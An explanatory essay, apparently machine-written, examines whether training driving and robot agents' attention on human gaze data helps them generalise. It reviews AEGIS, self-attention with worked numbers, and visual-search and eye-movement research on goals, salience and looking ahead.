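# Using Human Gaze to Supervise the Attention of Learned Agents

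## The argument for training machine attention on human gaze

Gaze supervision is a method for training neural networks that act on camera images. Researchers record where people look while doing a task, then penalise the network during training when the parts of the image it weights most heavily differ from where people looked. They hope the resulting agent will rely on what matters for the task, cope better with new settings and be easier for people to understand.

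Researchers want to use human gaze to prevent causal confusion, in which a learner relies on something that accompanies the right action in the training data but isn't what makes that action right. In *AEGIS*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent by trial and error to turn left across oncoming traffic in a driving simulator. A separate controller steered, so the agent only had to learn when to brake and when to accelerate. It completed the turn without a collision 71% of the time in the town where it trained, but 33% of the time in another town. From the agent's internal attention, Zhuang and colleagues concluded that it was acting on the sidewalk instead of the oncoming car. This might work for a while on one set of streets, where a certain view of the sidewalk may well appear at about the moment when it is safe to go, but it need not work on others.

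A person making the same turn would presumably look at the car, and the idea behind gaze supervision is to pass that habit on.

### Why people move their eyes

People have to choose where to look because their eyes see sharply only in the fovea, a patch of the retina that covers a few degrees of the visual field. Vision gets worse quickly outside it. The density of cone receptors drops by more than a factor of ten within the central few tens of degrees, according to Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026) in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* The brain also gives the centre of the view far more than its share of the visual cortex. The finest detail comes from an even smaller area, the foveola, which *Finely tuned eye movements enhance visual acuity* puts at less than 0.1% of the visual field.

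The eyes jump roughly three times a second and rest between jumps. The jumps are saccades, and the rests are fixations, during which the viewer takes in detail from one place. For people searching a scene, *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* gives average fixation durations between 180 and 275 milliseconds. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, describes placing the fovea as a choice about where to use limited computational resources. People fixate only a small part of their surroundings. Beatson and colleagues report that when someone makes a peanut butter sandwich, nearly all the fixations fall on the jar, the knife, the bread or the hands.

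Attention can also move while the eyes stay still. *Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm* (Naber, Savva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overt attention, where the eyes move to the thing attended to, from covert attention, where they don't. A driver can keep looking at the car in front while attending to a cyclist at the edge of view. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz was probably the first to study covert attention systematically. *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* describes how he sat in a darkened room with his eyes fixed on a small pinhole, the only thing visible, and found that he could attend to a region away from it. Lindsay describes a modern version in which volunteers stare at a central point while a cue tells them where a faint or brief stimulus will probably appear. They do worse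 when it appears somewhere else.

An eye tracker measures overt attention directly. Researchers need indirect techniques to measure covert attention, as *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* explains. Gaze supervision therefore uses a record of where the eyes pointed.

The argument for gaze supervision depends on top-down control, the steering of attention by the viewer's goals and knowledge. A driver who intends to turn left at a junction, and who knows which lane the danger comes from, looks down that lane. Salience, which is how strongly a place stands out from its surroundings whatever the viewer's goal, can also draw the eyes, as a flashing billboard beside the junction does, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

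*Terms of debate* (Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues, 2024), a glossary negotiated by visual-search researchers from rival camps, identifies two uses of "top-down" in their field. Some researchers apply it to any guidance that does not come from the stimulus, including the after-effects of past rewards and of repetition, while others reserve it for guidance by goals. Gaze supervision needs guidance by goals, along with whatever knowledge serves them, because a machine can learn about the task from a fixation only if the task influenced where the person looked.

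### Agents, policies and what their training leaves out

A learned agent has learned from data or reward which action to take given what it observes. Its policy is the function that turns those observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a policy as a function that assigns a probability to each available action in each state of the environment.

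In imitation learning, a person performs a task while a computer records the situation and the person's action at each moment. In the simplest version, a policy then learns to produce the same action in the same situation.

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect.

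Neither method includes information about where to look. The driving agent gained 100 points for reaching its goal and lost 100 for a collision. An agent that times its turn by the sidewalk earns the same 100 points as one that times it by the car, as long as the sidewalk remains a reliable cue. Similarly, a demonstration records that the driver braked, but not which of the many things in view was the reason.

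Robot researchers have the same complaint about vision-language-action (VLA) policies, networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a robot can fail even when its policy has handled the instruction correctly, because the policy has missed a small or fleeting region such as a handle, a button or the point of contact. Standard training leaves the policy to infer those regions from the recorded actions. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) attributes slow training to the policy having to learn where to look and how to act at the same time. One of its examples is an assistive robot that has to fetch a particular medicine bottle from a cluttered cabinet.

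Gaze is an appealing way to fill the gap, partly because recording it takes little extra effort from the demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues listed human attention as one of five kinds of guidance that people can give a machine beyond step-by-step demonstrations of actions, and noted that an eye tracker can run during the demonstration.

### How self-attention weights an image

To train a network's attention on gaze, researchers need something inside the network to compare gaze with. In these systems that is usually self-attention, an operation in which each part of the input takes a weighted mix of information from itself and the other parts.

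The network first divides the image into a grid of patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers), called a visual token, for each patch. In Pani and Yang's example, a 16 × 16 grid gives 256 tokens. The driving agent computes its tokens with a small convolutional network, a standard kind of network for processing images.

Each token then passes through three learned transformations, which produce three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much information flows between them. The value is the information that flows. Stacking the vectors of all *n* tokens gives three matrices, Q, K and V, each with *n* rows and *d* columns, and the attention weights are

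weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, one number for each pair of tokens. Dividing by √d keeps these numbers in a manageable range. The softmax then raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total for the row, so every weight is positive and each row sums to one.

As an example with invented numbers, take an image of four patches, showing an oncoming car, the sidewalk, the road and the sky, and let *d* be 4. Suppose the road patch's query is (2, 1, 0, 1) and the car patch's key is (2, 1, 3, 1). Their dot product is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 6. Suppose also that the dot products of the same query with the sidewalk, road and sky keys are 4, 2 and 0.

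| Step | Oncoming car | Sidewalk | Road | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query · key | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Divided by √4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | 20.09 | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Weight | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The bottom line is one row of attention weights. The new vector for the road patch is the sum of 64% of the car's value, 24% of the sidewalk's, 9% of the road's own and 3% of the sky's. Multiplying the full matrix of weights by V does this last step for all the patches at once. Later layers convert the result into an action, which for the driving agent is a single number between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle).

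Because the row has to sum to one, the car's weight can rise only if another patch's weight falls. If the 6 and the 4 in the first line were swapped, the sidewalk would get a weight of 0.64, giving a toy version of the agent that failed in the second town.

An attention map displays the weights as an image over their patches. With one query per patch, there are as many rows of weights as patches, so getting a single map requires combining the rows. The robot policies avoid this because Pani and colleagues take one query from the written instruction and match it against the patches of each camera view, so a single row covers the whole image.

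### The five premises

A gaze heatmap is a distribution over the image, made by smoothing recorded or predicted fixations. Researchers can put it on the same grid of patches as the attention weights and penalize the mismatch during training, so that the weights move closer to the heatmap.

1. Goals direct where people look.
2. Gaze therefore marks what the task needs.
3. A network's self-attention can learn, through training, to mark the same places.
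4. An agent with this training acts on those places, and so holds up in new settings.
5. People can then understand the agent from its attention map.

Zhuang and colleagues make this argument explicitly in their paper on AEGIS, presented at CHI 2025, a conference on human factors in computing. They start with human drivers, whose top-down cognitive control and prior knowledge direct their attention to the objects that matter for the task. An experienced driver can pick out the cars and pedestrians ahead and ignore what is salient but irrelevant. They reason that since this selective focus supports the driver's decisions, an autonomous vehicle needs training in something similar. They therefore use human attention to guide the agent's self-attention, expecting the agent to learn which objects matter for the task and to generalise better as a result. On the fifth premise, they write that the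 alignment makes "the model's behavior more understandable to humans".

The argument for robots is similar but puts more weight on the link between gaze and action. Pani and Yang note that people handling objects look at the thing in their hands, the next target and important boundaries in the scene, and that their eyes often arrive before their hands. On this view, gaze indicates what a person is about to do as well as what is relevant now. Pani and Yang also claim that training on gaze makes robots more robust to changes in lighting and to sensor noise, and produces attention maps that make robots easier to trust. Pani and colleagues state the second premise in an especially strong form, calling gaze "a compact trace of the visual evidence used to support action decisions". They are claiming that fixations show what a decision was based on, not just that people look at relevant things.

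Zhang and colleagues give an older, more modest version of the argument. Human eyes resolve little detail outside the fovea, so people learn to look at the right place at the right time. An agent that learns attention from people might therefore learn which features of the scene to extract. This version is about learning the task better and does not rely on the fifth premise.

In the driving and robot studies, the agent receives no gaze data after training. It gets only camera images, plus the instruction and the state of its joints if it is a robot, so any benefit from gaze must come from what the network has already learned. The third premise is therefore a claim about a lasting change in the network. In practice, this also means nobody has to wear an eye tracker while the agent is working.

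The argument concludes that training on human gaze will produce attention that looks human, better performance, and decisions that people can understand. An agent can achieve some of these without the others. Its attention map might closely match a gaze heatmap even though it drives no better than before, or it might drive better while people draw the wrong conclusions from its map. Even if the first three premises are all true, they establish only that the agent's attention will look human.

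The fourth premise contains two claims, that the agent acts on the places its attention marks and that acting on them carries over to new settings. The fifth premise also requires the first claim, because a map can explain a decision only if the decision depended on what the map highlights. It does not require the second, because a map could still show people exactly why an agent failed in every new town.

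Support for the first premise has to come from psychology. Zhuang and colleagues cite a 2010 article on visual search by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe to show that top-down control can influence where people search. They cite it when discussing interpretability, seemingly because they think people will recognise attention shaped by a goal in a machine, since their own attention works that way.

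## How goals direct the eyes in visual search

The most famous evidence that goals direct the eyes comes from Alfred Yarbus, a Soviet researcher who recorded eye movements over Ilya Repin's painting *Unexpected Visitor*, in which a revolutionary comes home from exile and surprises his family. Before each viewing, Yarbus gave a different instruction, such as to estimate the ages of the people or to remember their clothes. The viewings lasted three minutes each, with a day or two between them. The eyes went to very different places after different instructions, and salience could not explain this because the painting never changed.

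Yarbus's demonstration used a single viewer, according to *The Changing Landscape*, a review of research on eye movements in scenes. The result was similar when Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026), in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, repeated it with 144 people and seven tasks adapted from the original. They divided the painting into seven areas and compared the share of viewing time each received. People almost ignored the furniture when estimating ages, remembering clothes or guessing how long the visitor had been away. They looked mainly at the children when asked what the family had been doing before the visitor arrived, and mainly at the visitor when asked how long he had been gone.

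Everyone did the seven tasks in the same order in one session, so some of the differences could come from growing familiarity with the painting. But familiarity alone seems unlikely to explain why people looked at the children on the fourth viewing and the man on the seventh.

*The Changing Landscape* also describes a replication by Castelhano and colleagues, in which the task changed where people fixated but not how long each fixation lasted. This result is convenient for gaze supervision because a gaze heatmap mostly records where people looked.

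Yarbus chose the task and observed the eye movements. Researchers have since tried to infer the task from the eye movements, which *Cognitive strategies revealed by clustering eye movement transitions* calls the inverse Yarbus problem. Greene and colleagues reported in 2012 that their classifiers could not do it. Borji and Itti replied in 2014 that it was possible, partly by reanalysing the same recordings with a different classifier, though they beat chance only modestly. Fačevicová and colleagues also beat chance, but this is an undemanding standard because, with seven tasks, a guess is right only one time in seven.

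The dispute barely weakens the first premise, which only requires that goals change where people look. A classifier can fail because it uses the wrong summary of the eye movements, or because two tasks need the same parts of the picture. The dispute is a bigger problem for the second premise, which requires inferring something about the task from gaze.

### From features to a priority map

Yarbus showed that goals affect where people look, but not how they do so. Psychologists have mostly studied this question through visual search, in which a person looks for a target among distractors. The experimenter varies the number of items and measures how much each extra item adds to the search time.

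*Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021) gives typical figures for how much each extra item slows a search. If the target is the odd one out, an extra item adds about one millisecond. If the target is a 2 among 5s, drawn in the squared-off digits of a calculator, an extra item adds 43 milliseconds when the 2 is there and 95 when it isn't. The increase is about double when the 2 is missing because people have to check everything before they can say so, whereas they find a target that is present about halfway through on average.

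Anne Treisman's feature integration theory, which she published with Garry Gelade in 1980, explains this difference with two stages. In the first, the visual system registers simple features such as colour and orientation across the whole scene at once, but separately, so it has "red" and "vertical" but not yet a red vertical bar. In the second, attention binds the features at one place into an object, and it can do this for only one or a few objects at a time. A single red item among green ones is easy to find because the first stage is enough. A red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical bars has no unique feature, so attention should have to move from item to item.

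People were faster at many of these combined searches than the theory predicted. In 1989, Wolfe, Cave and Franzel proposed an explanation called Guided Search. They kept Treisman's two stages but argued that features from the first stage can steer attention in the second. If people looking for the 2 know that it is purple, and half the digits are purple, they can skip the green ones, so the search time added by each extra item halves, from 43 milliseconds to about 21. Their preference for purple comes from what they know about the target, not from anything in the display.

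The target template is the viewer's stored representation of what they are looking for. Salience depends only on the scene, and a computer can estimate it from the pixels. How well an item matches the template also depends on the viewer, so it changes when the viewer starts looking for something else. A priority map combines influences like these and gives each place a value for how likely the viewer is to attend to it next. In these terms, top-down control is whatever the viewer's goals and knowledge contribute to the map.

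In *Weighting the factors affecting attention guidance during free viewing and visual search*, Chakraborty, Samaras and Zelinsky (2022) object that many computer models called "saliency" models have learned to detect faces, text or objects, and so already contain top-down knowledge.

Wolfe has revised Guided Search several times. In version 4, according to *Medium versus difficult visual search*, the value of an item is a weighted sum of its bottom-up activation (its salience) and its top-down activation (its match with the template), plus random noise. Version 6 keeps salience and the template and adds three more sources of guidance: what the viewer has attended to before, the value the viewer has learned to attach to things, and the structure and meaning of the scene.

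In version 6, Wolfe estimates that attention selects about 20 items a second, while the eyes fixate only three or four places in that time. Several items therefore get attention during each fixation without the eyes ever going to them, which matters for anyone who wants to learn from gaze.

Wolfe also proposes that searchers use two templates. A rough one guides attention, toward "yellow" and "curved" for someone who wants a banana, and a more exact one decides whether an item is the right banana. People can see that a line tilts half a degree from vertical, but the rough template can use the tilt to guide attention only when it differs from that of neighbouring lines by about 10 to 15 degrees. So even a perfectly goal-directed searcher will look at some yellow, curved things that aren't bananas.

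Biased competition, a theory Robert Desimone and John Duncan set out in 1995, describes a similar process in terms of neurons. Objects in view compete for the visual system's limited capacity, and a neuron that has two objects in its part of the visual field cannot respond fully to both. Keeping a target in working memory favors neurons that respond to the target's features, which helps the matching object win. Selection is the outcome of this competition, whereas Guided Search has a separate step that picks the highest point on a map.

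*Isolating the impact of a visual search template's color and form information* notes that a search template held in working memory may also draw attention involuntarily to distractors that share its features.

### A bright sign and a pedestrian

A small example with invented numbers shows how the same scene can send the eyes to different places. A driver has two things in view, a bright sign and a pedestrian in dark clothes, and is looking out for pedestrians. The sign has a salience of 0.9 and matches the template at 0.1. The pedestrian has a salience of 0.3 and a match of 0.9. Leaving out the noise,

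priority = (weight of salience × salience) + (weight of match × match)

| | Salience | Target match | Priority with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Priority with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright sign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 | 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 |
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42 | 0.06 + 0.72 = 0.78 |

If the weights on salience and on the match to the goal add up to one, the eyes go to the sign when salience has more than about 0.57 of the total, and to the pedestrian when it has less. So in this example, the eyes can go to the pedestrian even when the match has slightly less weight than salience.

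This assumes that the highest value always wins. Tan, Lleras and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the contributions of top-down and bottom-up processing on eye movements*, tested this assumption for salience against an alternative in which every item has some chance of being looked at first:

p(i) = S(i) / ΣS

Here S(i) is the salience of item *i*, and the sum is over all items. If the same rule held for priority, then with the second set of weights the driver would look first at the pedestrian 0.78 / 1.04 = 75% of the time and at the sign the other 25%.

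Tan and colleagues' experiment closely resembles the example of the sign and the pedestrian. They showed people pictures of small turtles on a beach. Every picture had one red turtle and one brighter turtle, either yellow or green, and most also had purple turtles. In the first experiment, 40 people saw the same pictures. Half of them looked around freely, while the other half searched for the red turtle and reported which way it faced.

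When a picture held only the red turtle and the bright one, the free viewers looked first at the bright turtle 37% of the time and at the red one 29% of the time. The searchers looked first at the bright turtle 9% of the time and at the red one 78% of the time. This tests the first premise directly, because the groups differed only in what they were trying to do.

The free viewers' results are also evidence that the eyes don't always go first to the item with the highest value. As the number of purple turtles rose from 2 to 16, the bright turtle's share of first fixations fell from 31% to 20%. If the most salient item always drew the first fixation, adding purple turtles should have made no difference, because they were the least salient items.

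In a second experiment, with another 40 people, Tan and colleagues changed the colour of the less salient turtles. Searchers looked first at the red turtle 44% of the time when it was among eight blue turtles, but only 23% of the time when it was among eight purple ones, which are closer to red. Free viewers looked at purple and blue turtles at fairly similar rates (5.6% and 4.6% per turtle), so the searchers had more trouble with purple mostly because it resembles the target's colour.

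### The first quarter of a second

The weights in the example stayed fixed, but the balance between salience and goals seems to change within a fraction of a second. Siebold, van Zoest and Donk (2011) measured this in *Oculomotor Evidence for Top-Down Control following the Initial Saccade*, using a grid of 17 × 17 short lines. All the lines were parallel except three, which were tilted 22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees from the rest. The larger the tilt, the more a line stood out.

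In Siebold and colleagues' first experiment, people searched for a one-pixel black dot that could be on any of the three odd lines. They could see it only by looking straight at it, and how much a line stood out did not predict whether it had the dot. The researchers analysed 11 people, who each did 540 trials, and used only the two-thirds of trials that had no dot, so that pressing the response key would not disturb the eye movements. They sorted each person's first saccades into five groups from fastest to slowest.

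The fastest saccades went most often to the line that stood out most and least often to the one that stood out least. Saccades that began more than about 250 milliseconds after the display appeared showed no such preference, and neither did second saccades, fast or slow.

That experiment could show that the influence of salience fades, but not that goals replace it, because the goal gave people no reason to prefer one odd line to another. In a second experiment, 12 new people each completed 1,080 trials in which they looked for the only one of the three lines that tilted to the right. Where their fastest first saccades landed depended on salience, not on the instruction. Slower first saccades landed on the target more often. Second saccades landed on the target about 70% of the time regardless of when they began, even though many were faster than the quickest first saccades.

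Siebold and colleagues conclude that salience affects vision briefly after an image appears and "has no effect thereafter". That is a strong claim for experiments with about a dozen people each, because failing to find an effect in so small a group does not show that there is none. One of the tests on second saccades was also right at the usual significance threshold, with *p* = 0.05. The gradual build-up of goal guidance is better supported. Wolfe cites separate work in which even guidance by colour, one of the simplest kinds, took 200 to 300 milliseconds to become fully effective.

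Tan and colleagues agree that goals take time to direct the eyes, but not that salience controls them until then. They also sorted first fixations by speed and found that searchers favored the target, the red turtle, even in the fastest fifth, where 29% of fixations landed on it and 15% on the bright turtle. In the slowest fifth, the figures were 57% and 5%. Free viewers had the same preferences at every speed, so the bright turtle's pull did not fade with time.

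On their account, a searcher whose eyes move early knows where some objects are but not yet which one is the target, so the eyes go to one more or less as a guess. They borrow the term "attentional limbo" for this period, in which neither salience nor the goal has much control.

The displays probably explain part of the disagreement. Siebold's lines formed a texture with only three places worth looking at, while Tan's turtles were well separated and offered many places to look. Tan's participants also had a colour to look for, and Tan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people picked out a target colour very early despite a salient distractor. Tan's displays were sparse enough to search easily, and Tan and colleagues warn that the results might not extend to harder searches or to clutter.

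The first quarter of a second of viewing matters less for a driver than it does in the laboratory. Siebold and colleagues explain their result by what the viewer has already taken in. Viewers know nothing about a display before it appears, but during each fixation they pick up information from the edges of vision and carry it over to the next. Someone who has been watching the same road for a minute has already gathered much of this information. Sudden appearances are an exception, and Tan and colleagues note that they capture attention more robustly than odd colours do. If a child runs into the road, capture draws the driver's eyes to something the driver's goal would also require them to look at.

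### Searching photographs

COCO-Search18 is the largest set of recordings of people searching photographs of everyday scenes, such as streets and kitchens. It has about 300,000 fixations from 10 people looking for 18 kinds of object, such as clocks, cars and bowls, in 6,202 images. About half of the images contain the target.

Chakraborty and colleagues used it to compare four influences on where people look. For each photograph they made a map of salience, based on contrast in brightness, colour and orientation, and a map of closeness to the centre, where people tend to look in any picture. A third map showed how many possible labels an image-recognition network gave each object, as a measure of uncertainty about what the object was. The fourth marked where the same network detected the target. They divided each photograph into 48 patches and fitted a statistical model to predict which patches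 people fixated. The table gives the model's *z*-values for the first two fixations after the search began. A higher value means stronger evidence that a map improves on the prediction made from the other three.

| Map | Target present, 1st fixation | Target present, 2nd fixation | Target absent, 1st fixation | Target absent, 2nd fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target features | 148 | 181 | 40 | 43 |
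| Salience | 64 | 55 | 78 | 75 |
| Object uncertainty | 19 | 15 | 46 | 52 |
| Closeness to centre | 66 | −4 | 66 | 5 |

When the target was there, its features predicted where people looked far better than anything else, starting with the first fixation. People needed an average of only 1.85 fixations to find it. The figures somewhat overstate how well the target map predicts guidance, because in these photographs the map is little more than a blob on the target. A search normally ends with the person looking at the target, so the map's score reflects that final look as well as the guidance that led to it. Still, people could hardly find the target so quickly without guidance.

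The right half of the table looks worse for the first premise. Someone searching for a clock has the same goal whether or not the room contains one, yet when the target was absent, the target map was among the weakest predictors of where people looked. Chakraborty and colleagues did not expect this, partly because earlier researchers had used eye movements to identify what kind of object people were looking for in pictures that didn't contain it.

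The map may be part of the problem. To get any detections in these photographs, Chakraborty and colleagues had to lower the network's confidence threshold from 90% to 2%. An object detected as a clock with 2% confidence might look nothing like a clock to a person.

The comparison also left out scene context, which Wolfe considers the most important of the newer additions to Guided Search. People know where things tend to be, so someone looking for a person checks the ground and other horizontal surfaces rather than the sky, and someone looking for a clock checks the walls even if nothing on them resembles a clock. The goal still guides the search, but through knowledge about places, which a map of target-like features would miss. Some of this effect may have been credited to the salience and uncertainty maps, since the shelves and tables where people expect to find things also tend to be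 full of contrast and half-recognisable objects.

Researchers collected COCO-Search18 to train a model that predicts people's search fixations, using inverse reinforcement learning. This method infers a reward that would explain recorded behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Each fixation counts as an action, and training produces a policy that generates fixations on a photograph much as a person would when searching for the same object. In 2022 Chakraborty and colleagues called this model the state of the art.

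Models like this are useful where no gaze has been recorded, but they are poor evidence of why people look where they do. A network trained on fixations learns whatever helps to predict them, including salience, habit and the tendency to look at the centre, and these influences are hard to separate afterwards. Chakraborty and colleagues used four cruder maps for this reason.

### The dispute over capture

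The psychologist Jan Theeuwes has long argued that salience can override the viewer's goals. In his typical experiment, people search for an item with a unique shape while ignoring another item with a unique colour. They respond more slowly when the uniquely coloured item is present. Theeuwes takes this to mean that the most salient item captures attention first, whatever the viewer is looking for. If he is right, a driver's gaze record will include many glances at salient objects that are irrelevant to driving, such as billboards.

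Charles Folk and colleagues replied with the theory of contingent capture, in which a distractor captures attention only if it has a property the viewer is looking for. In their experiments, a patch of colour that appeared just before the search drew the attention of people looking for a coloured target, but not of people looking for a target that appeared suddenly.

Later work partly supports both sides. Wolfe describes experiments by Hermann Müller's group in which people looked for something green among blue horizontal items. A red distractor slowed them more than an equally salient vertical one, apparently because searching for one colour makes people more open to distraction by colours in general. So the goal changes how much a distractor matters, as Folk would expect, but a red item still distracts people who are looking for green, as Theeuwes would expect.

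Tan and colleagues' results with a bright turtle are hard to reconcile with strong capture. They switched its colour randomly between yellow and green so that people could not learn to suppress one particular colour, and searchers still mostly ignored it. It did attract some attention, however. In the first experiment, it drew 11% of first fixations, compared with 8% for an average purple turtle, even though purple was more similar to the red they were looking for.

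Wolfe favours a suggestion by Lamy and colleagues that would make the dispute less dramatic. They suggest that a salient distractor raises one point on the priority map, and that attention goes there only when that point ends up the highest. Both camps could accept this and still disagree about how often attention goes to the distractor in the first couple of hundred milliseconds. They would have much less to disagree about by a person's third or fourth fixation.

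### Selection history

Much of what looks like guidance by goals could be habit. Awh, Belopolsky and Theeuwes argued in 2012 that dividing attention into top-down and bottom-up leaves out a third influence, which they called selection history. People find a red target faster if the previous target was also red. They are drawn to colours that earned them a reward earlier, and they respond faster to arrangements they have seen before, even without recognising them. These effects don't depend on how much the items stand out, and they can occur when the viewer does not intend to favour those items.

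Theeuwes has argued that all guidance by features is a form of priming by what came before. Wolfe thinks this is "a bit extreme", since people can direct their attention to everything blue in front of them without having just searched for something blue.

Wolfe (2018), in *Everything is Foreseen, Yet Free will is Given (Mishna Avot 3:15)*, adds that Theeuwes conflates volition with top-down guidance. Wolfe imagines arriving at a conference reception and deciding to look for Theeuwes. The decision is deliberate, but the search then runs largely automatically, and Wolfe doesn't choose whether to attend to each guest or potted plant. On this view, goals can guide attention even when it is fast and automatic.

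Wolfe nevertheless accepts Awh and colleagues' reasoning on the main point. Earlier versions of Guided Search treated the effects of history as top-down guidance because they come from the viewer and not from the stimulus. Version 6 lists history and learned value separately, though Wolfe considers the effects of history modest compared with those of scenes.

A person's history can make their gaze more or less useful as supervision. An experienced driver has learned where danger usually comes from, so a glance down that lane is useful to a machine even if it is habitual. But if the same driver goes to a country where traffic keeps to the other side, they will look the wrong way at the first junction out of habit. A policy trained on those fixations would be learning from a driver with a human form of causal confusion.

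### What AEGIS cites for its first step

Zhuang and colleagues cite Wolfe's "Visual search", a four-page article published in *Current Biology* in 2010. They claim only that top-down control can influence search. Wolfe is an obvious authority for this claim, because by then he had spent two decades on a theory in which the target template helps to steer attention. The experiments with turtles and photographs also support this claim.

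Research on visual search measures how people find things, so it doesn't support the point about interpretability. A person can be very good at finding pedestrians without being able to tell from an attention map why a car braked.

Zhuang and colleagues make a bolder claim in their introduction, that top-down control and prior knowledge "heavily" influence human visual perception. They cite a 2018 review of selection history by Michel Failing and Jan Theeuwes. In a passage that Wolfe quotes, Failing and Theeuwes argue that several biases in attention come from neither the viewer's current goals nor the salience of the things in view. The review supports the claim by Zhuang and colleagues if "top-down" includes the after-effects of past rewards, as it does for some contributors to the glossary by Liesefeld and colleagues. But it gives little support to the claim that a driver's current task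 directs their gaze.

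## What gaze reveals about what a task needs

Even when goals steer the eyes, people may not look at everything a task needs, and they may look at things it doesn't need. Someone making tea can turn a tap by feel, and may look out of the window while the water runs. So the second premise, that gaze marks what the task needs, requires separate evidence. The best evidence comes from people doing everyday tasks with their hands.

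### Looking just before acting

Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999), in *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, recorded three people making tea in a small university kitchen. A head-mounted camera filmed both the view and the eye, so the researchers could locate gaze to within about one degree of visual angle, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. They went through about 36,000 video frames, noting what the eyes and hands were doing.

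On average, the eyes reached an object 0.56 seconds before the hands started towards it. The eyes left for the next object 0.61 seconds before the hands had finished. While someone was handling an object, fewer than 5% of fixations went to irrelevant parts of the room.

*Eye movements in natural behavior* (Hayhoe and Ballard, 2005) describes a "just-in-time" strategy, in which people collect each piece of information when the task requires it. The places they look at can be very specific. Someone pouring tea looks at the tip of the spout, and a cricket batsman looks at the spot where the ball is about to bounce. Skilled batsmen look there about 100 milliseconds earlier than less skilled ones.

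Salience could not explain that look, because nothing yet distinguishes the spot from the ground around it. *Eye guidance in natural vision* (Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2011) makes this argument and reviews an experiment in which people walked through a virtual environment, avoiding some obstacles and deliberately running into others. Only 15% of their fixations fell on the background, whereas a salience model predicted more than 70%.

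These results support the second premise fairly well, although three tea-makers is a small sample. The half-second lead also depends on the task. *Coordinating Vision and Action* reports that it differs even between making tea and making sandwiches.

The 5% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it covers only the time someone spent handling objects, not searching, crossing the room or waiting. Land and colleagues also examined 80 fixations that one person made while filling the kettle and switching it on, and could assign a definite function to 32. These located an object for later use, directed the hand to a place, guided two objects together (such as the kettle and its lid) or checked something like the water level. About 25 more had a looser connection to the task, and most of the rest explored parts of objects that the person was not using. So gaze was nearly always on the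 right object, but the researchers often could not identify why.

### Looking ahead

People also look at things well before they need them. A look-ahead fixation lands on an object that the person will use later, with at least one fixation elsewhere in between. *Look-ahead fixations during visuomotor behavior* (Sullivan, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study of model-building in which about 20% of fixations were look-aheads, most often about 2.5 seconds before the action.

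Sullivan and colleagues recorded 23 people putting up a two-person tent, a longer and less familiar task than making tea. Only 35% of the look-ahead fixations came within 10 seconds of the person handling the object, and 75% came within 100 seconds. More than half were on objects that were not involved in the current step.

Some look-ahead fixations, in which people glance at objects they are about to use, probably reflect planning. In *The eyes have it*, Forde, Rusted and colleagues studied a patient with action disorganisation syndrome, which disrupts everyday sequences of actions. When he made tea, he never looked ahead to the objects he was about to use, as healthy volunteers did, and he looked at irrelevant objects more often. This is a single case, however, and Sullivan and colleagues accept that some look-ahead fixations may be incidental.

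Look-ahead fixations make gaze harder to use as supervision in imitation learning. If a demonstrator threading a tent pole glances at the pegs a minute before picking them up, the heatmap for that moment marks the pegs, but the recorded action is threading the pole. Pani and Yang's point that the eyes arrive before the hands holds for a look half a second before a grasp, but a policy has no simple way to tell that look from one a minute before.

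### Using things without looking at them

The tea-makers rarely looked at their own hands, or again at an object once they had hold of it. One of them adjusted the tap by touch several times while the kettle filled, looking only at the stream of water. Touch was also enough for him to lift the lid off the teapot while he looked elsewhere in the room.

The person doesn't look at the tap because their hand already provides the information they need, but a robot with only cameras and joint-position readings may have to see the tap to turn it. Training the robot to attend where the person looked could draw its attention away from something it needs to see more than the person did.

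Memory has a similar effect. The same tea-maker had seen a box of sweeteners on a shelf 68 seconds before he needed it. When he did need it, his eyes jumped 70 degrees to just below the shelf, then reached the box in two smaller movements. The recording of that moment doesn't show that he was relying on an earlier look.

People can also look at something without taking in the part that matters. Hayhoe and Ballard describe an experiment by Triesch and colleagues in which people sorted virtual bricks of two heights onto conveyor belts. Sometimes a brick changed size while the person was moving it. People rarely noticed when size was irrelevant to the sorting rule. They noticed more often when they needed the size both to pick up the brick and to place it than when they needed it only to pick it up. Some missed the change even while looking straight at the brick.

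A gaze heatmap would mark the brick in every version of this experiment, although people used different information about it in each. Hayhoe and Ballard conclude that a fixation "does not uniquely specify the cognitive event" behind it. This counts against Pani and colleagues' description of gaze as a trace of the evidence behind a decision, because gaze may show which object the evidence came from but not what information the person took from it.

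### A pedestrian at the edge of view

Suppose a driver is watching the car in front when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, 10 degrees to the left. The driver notices the movement from the corner of the eye and brakes. The driver will probably look at the pedestrian too, but perhaps only after their foot has started moving to the brake, and may not look at all if the danger passes quickly. When the driver decides to brake, the eye tracker records their gaze on the car in front.

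The second premise fails here because the gaze record does not include the one thing the driver needed. An agent trained on that frame would learn to attend to the car.

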